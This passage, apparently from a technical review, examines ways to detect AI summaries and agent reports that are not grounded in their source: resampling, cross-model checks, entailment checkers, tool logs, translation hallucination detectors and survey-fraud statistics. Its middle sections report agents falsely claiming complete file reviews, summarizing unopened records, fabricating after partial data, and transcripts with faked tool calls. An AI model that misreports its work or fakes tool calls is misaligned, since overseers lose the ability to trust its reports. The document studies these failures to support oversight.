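Semantic entropy estimates H(Y|X), the variation among outputs sampled from the same input. It is zero both for a system that writes one fixed text for every contract and for one that writes a different text for each contract but repeats it in every sample, so resampling gives both a perfect score. As described earlier, entropy also failed to detect template collapse in agents.

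Resampling is less likely to detect stock text when the model has a strong default. Suppose a model generates a contract's notice period without using the contract, and its answer is thirty days 95% of the time. Ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, and the operator will conclude that the answer is reliable. If the model is evenly split between thirty and sixty days, ten samples will all agree only about once in 500 tries. Resampling is therefore weakest on standard terms, where the model's defaults are strongest. If a contract has an unusual notice period, the model may give the same wrong answer in every sample.

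Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024).

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on trivia and science questions. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is often worse than guessing. The definition makes this nearly inevitable, because correct answers sometimes vary across samples and self-consistent errors don't. More importantly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent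 ones, or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

Models can also be consistently wrong about facts they have stored. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations by models that had the right answer in memory and found that 9–43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that existing remedies did little to reduce these high-certainty errors.

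Long texts add another cause, because each sentence has to fit the ones before it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented biographical details to match. When the model repeated the biography, the versions were very similar, but when asked only about the profession, it gave inconsistent answers. Similarly, a summary might call a lease a services agreement in its first sentence and then list the usual terms of a services agreement.

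In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a similar effect within single responses. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). A model's output may vary at the first false claim, but once that claim is in the text, the next ones are easy to predict. An operator who finds one unstable claim in a summary should therefore also check the stable claims after it.

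### Asking a second model

A different model might not make the mistake that one model keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues found some support for this, as Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this to build a better detector. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses the second model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is correct. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier using the model's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825, while one using Llama 3.1 70B's activity had 0.874. Combining the two added little. An operator could therefore check a closed commercial model with an open one, but training the classifier requires answers marked right or wrong.

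Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, such as which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and to choose a "correct" answer to each. The researchers then shuffled the options and gave the questions to 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families.

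The models matched the chosen answer in 54% of the questions they answered, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another version, the first model wrote a paragraph about the imaginary concept before writing the question. The other models never saw the paragraph, but they chose the "correct" answer 86% of the time. Most models answered nearly all of these questions, although many had refused some of the simpler ones.

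Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. When the first model had written a paragraph, the "correct" option was usually the longest. The researchers answered 340 questions themselves and matched the chosen answer 35% of the time on the first kind and 55% on the second, which is better than chance but well below the models' results. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and some older ones did not show the effect.

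The two studies differ mainly in the task. Tan and colleagues asked models real questions with open answers, which can be wrong in many ways, while Zhou and colleagues asked for the most plausible invention from a short list. A model asked to summarize a missing contract is probably closer to the second case, because it fills the gap with whatever such contracts usually contain. Two models trained on similar text may both produce a thirty-day notice period, and their agreement would not be evidence of what the contract says. A second model is more useful if it receives the document by a separate route, since two models given the same blank input can agree without either having seen the contract.

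### What resampling adds

Defenders of resampling can reply that comparing outputs across a batch has the opposite weakness. Suppose a summarizer invents a different liability cap for each of eight contracts. A search for repeats finds nothing. But if three summaries of the same contract give caps of $2 million, $500,000 and $3 million, the operator knows that something is wrong. Resampling would also catch the imaginary diagnoses described earlier, which ranged from normal findings to melanoma for the same nonexistent image.

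Resampling also works on a single item. A lawyer with only one contract has no other summaries to compare, but can have the model summarize that contract five times. For questions with one short answer, agreement between samples can be a very good guide to correctness. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement had an AUROC of 0.891 for telling right from wrong answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 0.694 for perplexity and 0.636 for the model's stated confidence.

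However, repeated sampling takes more compute. Five extra samples require six runs instead of one, and checking each claim in a 25-claim summary against all five samples takes 125 comparisons.

Because the two signals fail in different places, it helps to read them together.

| | Content differs between contracts | Content is the same for all contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated samples agree** | "Ninety days' notice" on every run, with other periods for other contracts. Probably grounded, unless the model makes the same mistake each time. | "Thirty days' notice" on every run for every contract. Stock text, or contracts that really are alike. |
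| **Repeated samples disagree** | "Arbitration in Geneva", then "arbitration in Zurich" for a Swiss supplier; "Singapore", then "Hong Kong" for a Singaporean one. Probably guesses based on the supplier's address. | "Thirty days' notice", then "sixty days' notice", in the same proportions for every contract. Random stock text, or an unclear clause on a shared form. |

Resampling alone gives a good score to the whole top row, including the stock text, and comparing contracts alone does the same for the whole left column, including the invented arbitration clauses.

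An operator with several samples for each contract can also estimate the mutual information between contract and answer. Suppose all eight contracts produce the same split of seven, two and one for the notice period. The average entropy within a contract is 1.16 bits, and so is the entropy of all 80 answers pooled. The difference is zero, so the answers carry no information about which contract they came from. If each contract consistently produced a different notice period from the others, the difference would be 3 bits.

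With only ten samples per contract, chance differences between contracts will usually push the estimate above zero even if the model ignores the text. The operator can correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the 80 answers among the contracts and checking how large the estimate gets by chance. The arbitration clauses would still score above zero, because the supplier's address influences them.

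## The case for checking what the system read

An operator who compares summaries, edits contracts or resamples has to infer from the system's outputs what happened to its input. Looking at the input can be simpler. If a summary gives a liability cap of $2 million, the operator can search the contract for that figure. If the summarizer is an agent, the operator can also check the execution trace to see whether the contract entered its context. Both checks need only one summary.

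### Checking each claim against the document

Automatic checkers usually split a summary into sentences or claims and test each one against the source. Some use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the source entails each one. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used such a model to check 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

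Others use a language model as a judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the judge a document and one sentence from its summary, and instructs it to accept the sentence only if the document supports every factual claim in it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) compared judges with entailment models by adding increasing numbers of factual errors to correct answers. The judges' scores generally tracked the errors less closely than the entailment models' scores did. But the judges had a reference answer to compare with, which is easier than searching a long contract.

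LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 11 datasets in which people have labeled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* limits the benchmark to whether a document supports a claim and leaves aside other kinds of hallucination. The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

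In November 2026, the best checker was a system combining three commercial models, with a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, and the best single model scored 79.45% (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026, *GauntletScore*). Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells the combined system. On average, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would wrongly flag four or five claims in an entirely accurate 25-claim summary, and it would accept nearly a quarter of invented claims. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found a similar balanced accuracy, 77.4%, when GPT-4o checked summaries that people had annotated.

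Checkers did worse on one of the 11 datasets, AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. The six published systems with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9–67.8% on it. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 76.45%, partly because it checked the summaries sentence by sentence. This lead is uncertain because the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, and their system caught 33 of them. Over the whole benchmark, the system's accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more, and most supplier contracts are much longer than that.

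### Long documents and vague claims

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic metrics on summaries of court judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. For each sentence s in a summary, they found the most similar passages in the source, scored the sentence against each one, and kept the highest score:

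score(s) = max_k M(s, d_k)

Here M is the metric and d_k is one of the passages. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

The scores often changed when the researchers reworded a summary without changing its meaning. Several metrics handled equivalent negations poorly, as when "the clause remains in force" becomes "the clause does not lapse". The scores also changed with the length of the passages. On the court judgments, one metric's average score for the same summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each matching sentence came with two neighboring sentences on each side.

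In principle, taking the highest score favors vague claims. "The agreement contains confidentiality provisions" needs only one matching passage, and a long contract offers many candidates. The evidence is mixed. Mujahid and colleagues measured how general a claim was by its average similarity to every sentence in the source. General claims scored higher on the computer science papers but lower on the court judgments and the stories. Many of the general claims about judgments and stories probably condensed a long argument or plot, which makes them harder to confirm than a stock remark about confidentiality. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so nobody can tell which scores were right.

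Even a perfect checker would accept a stock summary that happened to fit the contract. To learn whether the summarizer had the contract, an operator needs a record of what it did before writing.

### Which files an agent opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on a software team's backlog. Each task involves at least 100 files, but the commercial models could have fitted all of a task's files in context at once. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

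The program counted a file as touched if a tool result the model received contained at least one line found in no other file. The file's name alone was not enough. The program ignored capitalization and punctuation when it compared lines. In a folder of contracts based on one standard form, the confidentiality clause could have come from any of them, but a line giving the price would identify a particular contract. If two contracts were identical, neither would have a unique line, so the program would leave both out of the count.

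This rule is lenient, since an agent could read one line of a file and get credit for all of it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model compared each final report with the list of unread files. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report misled the user, either by falsely claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

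Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. The table shows how often agents failed to report them.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
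| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, because agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, though many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot. The misses depended on what the agents had read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had entered their context and 1.8% when it hadn't. Disclosing the gaps still helps users, because they then know to look further, which they wouldn't know from a false report.

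Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of the normal rate for file reviews.

### Summaries of unopened records

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, studied agents in four simulated public services, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning. When they told ten models to write a short file summarizing the files in the directory, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the service's records in only 50.0%. The paper does not report the overlap, but in at least 36% of runs, agents must have produced something without opening the records.

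Some of those summaries may have been acceptable. The agents could read a general description of the workspace, and a list of files with a line about each might satisfy such a loose request. But a city official who asked for a summary of budget proposals would expect the agent to have opened them.

The pattern reversed when the prompt set no task. Agents then read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or chose their own task in only 18.7%. So the models could find and open the records, but many didn't when they had a summary to write. The ten models were mostly small or old by late 2026, and the rates varied widely between them.

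Without a log, it can be impossible to tell what went wrong. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors. It found 3 of 6 when it checked papers one at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 in a final round of 48 papers. In that round it also reported phrases that were in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them.

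Parekh and colleagues describe this as a failure at large batch sizes, but their design doesn't establish that. The 48 papers came in six batches of eight, and the model had earlier found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. One extra paper seems unlikely to explain such a collapse. They also didn't count the invented errors in each round, so they can't show that invention grew steadily with the workload. They tested one model and scored only one run per condition.

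The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that some fetches may have failed silently. With a log of the returned text, they could have told whether the model misread the papers or never received them. Even without a log, source comparison would have worked well here, because each reported error was a claim that a certain phrase appeared in a certain paper. A plain text search for "telepathic squirrel" would have exposed that error immediately.

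### When only part of the data arrives

An agent can open the right file and still receive only part of it. As described earlier, Kaynar and colleagues broke agents' tools in various ways and found that truncated data led to the most fabrication. But these failures differed in more than the content the agent received, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They made the same tool fail at the same point in 27 tasks and varied only what it returned.

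Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data. The rate was 19.8% when the tool returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. All four models fabricated more often after partial data than after a report that the data was unavailable, though the difference was slight for the smallest model (37% against 33%).

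Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, meaning that an agent accepts bad data on the first read and builds on it. In the main experiment, when a tool returned truncated or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Telling them never to invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with truncated data, since an agent that hasn't detected a problem has no reason to treat its values as invented.

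They also built a monitor that compares the agent's answer with its log. Their first version asked a language model whether the answer looked fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The final version relies mainly on ordinary code, which extracts the main figures from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If the answer is a total or an average, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. A language model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task. When the monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once. Once an error has appeared, a second component checks the agent after each step and can prompt it to try another approach.

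With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But for truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because it acts only after an error and a truncated result doesn't produce one. Even if it had acted, the checks on the final answer would often have passed. For example, the $32,000 revenue total described earlier was the correct sum of the rows in the log.

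A summary based on only the first half of a contract would likewise match its log. To catch the omission, an operator has to compare the log with outside information, such as the file's actual length or page count.

### Reading through a subagent

Many agents can delegate reading to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that open the files and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation by requiring six models to delegate in 600 runs and forbidding it in another 600. They counted a file as touched if the main agent or a subagent had received one of the file's unique lines.

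| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file unread | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. Far fewer were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, even though reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, as its reports were misleading slightly more often when it had to delegate.

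The main agent in such a system may never receive the documents. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when a subagent's report is wrong. They asked 14 models to summarize scientific papers and novels with the help of a subagent that returned five-sentence summaries without the source text. In each summary, they replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, the subagent might report that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, is based on convolution when it is really based on attention.

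The agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases. They did so for 26.8% of the items that the same model had answered correctly without a subagent, so the false report often replaced a correct answer. In a separate test with questions about long documents, agents adopted the subagent's false answer 94.7% of the time, probably because they had little other information.

Instructions helped only a little. In six models, telling the agent to compare the report with its own knowledge lowered adoption of false claims from 39.0% to 29.3%, but also lowered accuracy with correct reports from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling it to verify conflicting reports with further tool calls lowered adoption to 35.2% without reducing accuracy.

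The main agent's log would have looked normal in all these cases, with a successful call and a plausible summary for every document. An operator who relies on logs also needs the subagents' logs, which would show whether a subagent had opened the document. The operator could find errors in a subagent's report only by comparing it with the source.

### What a log cannot show

The main objection to this approach is that a log shows only that text reached the model, not that the model used it. In OverclaimBench, for example, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty mathematical proof and asked whether it was ready for approval. In runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, standard form without mentioning the change. It also described every step as justified, although the faulty one had no justification. A log of these runs would still show that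 the model had received the whole proof.

Arbel and Hoffman's models made a similar mistake with the redrafted contracts. It is also not rare for agents to receive evidence without reporting it. In the main OverclaimBench runs, agents failed to report 16.8% of the defects for which they had received all the evidence, though they may have forgotten some of these or left them out of a one-page report rather than overlooked them. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the records in all 60 runs in which the prompt told it to look at the files and see what needed doing, but in 35% of those runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

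A log is much stronger evidence when the source text is missing from it than when the text is present. If no part of a contract reached the model, either directly or through a subagent, the summary can depend on the contract only through clues such as the file name, however detailed it is. An operator can therefore reject a summary because the log lacks the contract's text, but finding the text there isn't enough reason to approve one.

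Text that reaches the system usually has some influence. Yang and colleagues also planted plausible wrong answers in web search results, and agents repeated those answers 68.0% of the time. They could measure this because they had changed the text. To find out whether a particular clause influenced a summary, an operator would likewise have to edit the clause and rerun the pipeline.

The log also has to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An operator should therefore take the log from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent's own account.

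### Whether skipped reading makes outputs alike

These five studies show that agents often write without reading the material, or after reading only part of it. None reports how similar the fabricated outputs are, so the studies leave open whether texts written this way resemble one another more than texts based on a full reading do.

Kozachek and Srivastava came closest. They mapped the outputs of all 2,400 runs by the words they contained and found that runs of the same model tended to lie close together. They also classed a run as boilerplate if every file it wrote was very short, followed a generic template, or contained no number, unit or entry from the records. Of the 305 runs that wrote a file without being given a task, 37% wrote only boilerplate. But they judged each run separately and did not compare the outputs of agents that had opened the records with those of agents that hadn't.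 Parekh and colleagues' invented phrases are all absurd in much the same way, but the study gives only a few examples.

Comparing OverclaimBench's reports wouldn't answer the question, because all 20 of a model's attempts at a task used the same files. Their similarity would only show how much reports vary when the input stays the same. A proper test would give agents one task with many different sets of files, then compare the reports on sets they read with the reports on sets they skipped.

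Kozachek and Srivastava's released data would allow a small version of this test. The summary prompt was identical in all four services, and in half of the runs with that prompt the agent never opened the records. If skipped reading leads to stock text, the summaries from these runs should be more alike across services than those from the other half. The difference might be hard to see, because the general description in each workspace already identified the service to the agent.

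## How often sameness gives false alarms and misses

The usefulness of a repeated output as a warning sign depends on how often grounded outputs resemble one another and how often ungrounded ones do. The most direct evidence comes from machine translation, where professional translators judged outputs that a check for repeats had flagged.

### A test on annotated translations

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* used an ordinary German-to-English model with 77 million parameters. Unlike earlier researchers, its team did not provoke errors by adding bad training data or tampering with the sentences. They had the model translate about 1.3 million new sentences and ran ten detection methods on the results. From each method they took up to 250 of the worst-scoring translations and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 0.4%. Many translations came up under several methods, so the translators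 had 3,415 to read.

The translators found 294 hallucinations, meaning translations with content detached from the source. Of these, 118 had nothing that matched the source, 90 kept some trace of it, and 86 were loops of repeated text. The check for repeated translations used Raunak and colleagues' rule, plus a filter that kept only the 1% of translations with the lowest estimated quality.

| Translators' verdict | All annotated translations | Flagged as repeats |
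|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 18 |
| Lesser error, such as a wrong name | 1,073 | 19 |
| Hallucination: loop | 86 | 2 |
| Hallucination: partly detached | 90 | 1 |
| Hallucination: fully detached | 118 | 7 |
| Total | 3,415 | 47 |

Ten of the 47 translations the check flagged were hallucinations, a precision of 21%. It found 3% of all the hallucinations and 6% of the fully detached ones, which it was designed to catch. A separate check for loops flagged 32 translations, all of them hallucinations, but missed 54 of the 86 loops.

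These percentages come from a sample of translations that at least one of the ten methods had picked out, so any hallucination that escaped all of them is missing. The selection rule allowed up to 250 repeats, which suggests that the 47 were all the check flagged in the 1.3 million translations. If so, the precision applies to the whole collection, but the true recall is below 3%. The researchers expected about 0.2% of the translations, or roughly 2,600, to be hallucinations, and the ten that the check caught would be only 0.4% of those.

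### Repeats that the check missed

The poor recall is surprising because the fully detached translations did repeat. The 118 translations contained only 44 different texts. At most 43 of those texts could have appeared just once, so at least 75 translations shared their text with another. For example, the model produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful" both for a sentence about opening the windows to enjoy a view and for one about mobile phones.

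If the source sentences were all different, at least 75 translations counted as repeats, yet the check flagged only seven, probably because of its quality filter. Raunak and colleagues used LASER, a similarity model, but the annotated test appears to have used COMET-QE, which predicts how highly a person would rate a translation. COMET-QE missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, and using it to filter another detector's results removed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that detector had found. The researchers did not report results for the check without its filter, so this explanation is an inference.

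Dropping the filter would cause many false alarms. In Raunak and colleagues' experiment, about 1.4% of translations from the model trained on clean data were repeats. At that rate, 1.3 million translations would include about 19,000 repeats. Even if all 2,600 expected hallucinations were among them, about 86% of the flags would be wrong. An operator therefore needs a filter, and the test shows that the choice of filter matters a lot.

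Searching the training data for the repeated texts would not have worked either, because only four of the 44 were exact copies of training translations. The others contained long passages that were common in the training data.

### Other detectors on the same translations

The best detector that needed no reference translation in the original test was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, a measure of its confidence. Resampling also did fairly well. The researchers randomly disabled parts of the network to get ten alternative translations, then measured how similar these were to the original translation. Hallucinations usually changed more than other translations did.

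They also used the alternatives to repair 200 low-confidence translations. Replacing each original with the alternative that COMET-QE rated highest raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85%. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, as one would expect if some of them are stock sentences that the model produces repeatedly. This is the weakness of resampling described earlier.

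Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tried newer detectors on the same data. They counted 323 hallucinations, apparently because they included 29 of the lesser errors. The table gives each detector's AUROC score and its precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
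|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | Probability of the translation | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | Estimated influence of the source on each word | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | Predicted human rating | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | Similarity of meaning | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | Similarity of meaning | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
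| XNLI | Whether source and translation entail each other | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

LaBSE, which compares each translation with its source, found 90% of the hallucinations with 26% precision, while the check for repeats found 3% with 21% precision. LaBSE's training also resembles a retrieval test, since the model learns to pick a sentence's true translation from several candidates. This is good evidence for detecting hallucinations by matching outputs to inputs, at least in translation.

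The table also supports the suspicion about the filter. LASER, which the original estimator used, was much better than COMET-QE at detecting fully detached hallucinations, and LaBSE was better still. A check that combined repeats with LaBSE might do far better than the one in the annotated test, but LaBSE alone might be enough.

Partly detached hallucinations are harder to detect than fully detached ones. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports how often LaBSE wrongly flags other translations when it catches 90% of each type of hallucination. The rate was 0.5% for fully detached hallucinations, 29% for partly detached ones and 50% for loops. The paper's own detector flags translations where the model distributes its attention over the source words in an unusual way. Across all types, it wrongly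 flagged 48% of other translations, compared with 59% for model confidence and 27% for LaBSE.

The ranking may not hold for other languages, models or tasks. *HalOmi* (2023) tested detectors on 18 language pairs and found that signals from inside the model worked best for languages with little training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues extended the study of hallucinations to GPT models and over 100 language pairs in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, because earlier research had concentrated on small models for two languages. Contract summaries differ even more from the 2022 test because they are longer and have many acceptable wordings.

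### Innocent reasons for sameness

A check for repeated outputs can flag correct work. Two German sentences can have the same correct English translation. Summaries of different contracts may be alike because the contracts share a standard form, or because the company requires the same headings and closing disclaimer in every summary. The headings and disclaimer are easy to remove before the comparison, but what the contracts have in common is harder to remove.

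Short answers often match because most cases are ordinary. If 90% of a clinic's X-rays show no pneumonia, correct answers to "Is there pneumonia?" for two randomly chosen X-rays will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Comparing several facts at once reduces these matches but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose 80% of a company's contracts require thirty days' notice, 70% run for twelve months, and 60% cap liability at the fees paid. If these terms are independent, two randomly chosen contracts will both have all three about 11% of the time (0.8² × 0.7² × 0.6²). Eight contracts form 28 pairs, so even a perfect summarizer would produce about three such matches on average. The real number would probably be higher, because standard forms tend to bundle the usual terms together.

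Models may also have a narrow style. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into only two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed the answers and did not find two groups. They also criticized the baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because two answers to the same prompt will naturally be more alike than that. This explained much of the measured sameness, though some remained. They do not settle whether the hivemind is real, but they found that different prompting reliably made answers more varied.

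These studies concern many answers to one request, while an operator compares answers about different documents, but the operator can easily make the same mistake with the baseline. All the summaries in a batch answer the same instruction about the same kind of document, so they will look suspiciously alike next to unrelated texts. A fairer baseline is a set of summaries that the same system wrote, under the same instruction, for other contracts it is known to have used.

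### Near-duplicates in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have had a similar argument about people. An interviewer who wants to avoid work can copy a real interview and change a few answers, which leaves a near-duplicate in the data. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched for such copies in more than 1,000 public survey datasets. For each respondent, they found the other respondent with the most matching answers and recorded the percentage of answers that matched. They treated a match above 85% as suspicious. If more than 5% of a survey's respondents had such a match, they judged that the survey probably contained faked data. Nearly one in five surveys exceeded that limit.

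They based the 85% threshold partly on simulations in which 1,000 imaginary respondents answered 100 yes-or-no questions, with both answers apparently equally likely. On average, a respondent's closest match gave the same answer on 66% of questions, and no match exceeded 85% in 100,000 simulated surveys. Two long-running American surveys also had almost no matches above the threshold.

The Pew Research Center, which runs many opinion surveys, disputed the method. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) pointed out that two people are far more likely to agree on most questions than on all of them. If they have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, their chance of agreeing on all 100 is less than 1%, but their chance of agreeing on at least 85 is more than 99%.

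They repeated the simulations with more realistic questions, in which one answer was often more popular than the other. With 1,000 respondents and 60 questions, 15% of respondents in a typical simulated survey had a match above 85%. With 20 questions, 91% did. Questions with fewer possible answers also raised the rate, as did larger samples, which gave each respondent more people to match.

Real surveys gave similar results. In four of Pew's American political surveys, which were closely supervised and showed no sign of fraud, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a match above the threshold. In a large survey on religion, the rate was at most 6% in random samples of about 1,000 people. But when Simmons and colleagues compared members of one group with each other, the rate was 39% for Mormons, 33% for atheists, 31% for Southern Baptists and 1% for Jews. Every group answered the same questions,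 so the differences probably came mainly from how much the members of each group agreed.

Robbins replied in *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), an article on the political science site Good Authority. He wrote that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey was not necessarily fraudulent. He also wrote that the tool had helped the Arab Barometer, which he directs, identify some faked interviews, and that another project had used the tool to discover that it had published the wrong data file.

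Both sides can be right, because the tool found real faults but a fixed threshold was a poor way to estimate how common fraud is. The same factors affect summaries. A threshold that works for 50 long, varied contracts may flag most of a year's output if the summaries cover only a few terms and the contracts follow one form. Pew's evidence covers only false alarms, not how many faked interviews the method would miss.

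In *Detecting Fabricated Interviews Using the Hamming Distance*, Blasius and Sausen (2023) replaced the fixed threshold with a statistical test. The Hamming distance between two interviews is the number of questions with different answers. Their test uses the distribution of answers in the whole dataset to determine whether chance could explain the similarity between two interviews. An operator could do the same with contract terms, but should take the distribution from the contracts themselves or from an earlier batch known to be good. If a model wrote "thirty days" for every contract in the current batch, that batch's distribution would make perfect agreement look normal.

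### How base rates affect a warning

Even a low rate of false alarms can swamp a check if ungrounded outputs are rare. Consider an illustrative pipeline that produces 10,000 summaries, of which 1% are ungrounded. Suppose that 60% of the ungrounded summaries are near-duplicates of others. None of these figures comes from a real system. Let f be the share of grounded summaries that are also near-duplicates. The probability that a flagged summary is ungrounded is:

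P(ungrounded | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × f)

| | f = 5% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded summaries flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Ungrounded summaries missed | 40 | 40 |
| Grounded summaries flagged | 495 | About 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 55% |

The check catches the same share of ungrounded summaries in both columns, but someone who reads every flagged summary has about five times as much to read in the first. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Even if the check caught all 100 ungrounded summaries at the higher false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

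The value of f also rises with batch size, as the match rate did with the number of survey respondents. Searching a year of saved outputs finds more stock text but also produces more false alarms unless the operator makes the threshold stricter.

The calculation spreads faults evenly over the pipeline, but a broken file reader would concentrate them. Suppose the pipeline handles 1,000 summaries a day, f is 5%, and 100 contracts arrive blank one day. There would be about 105 near-duplicates instead of the usual 50 or so, and 60 of them would be ungrounded. Although 43% of the flags would still be false alarms, the doubling of the daily count would be a clear reason to investigate.

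### What a comparison of outputs misses

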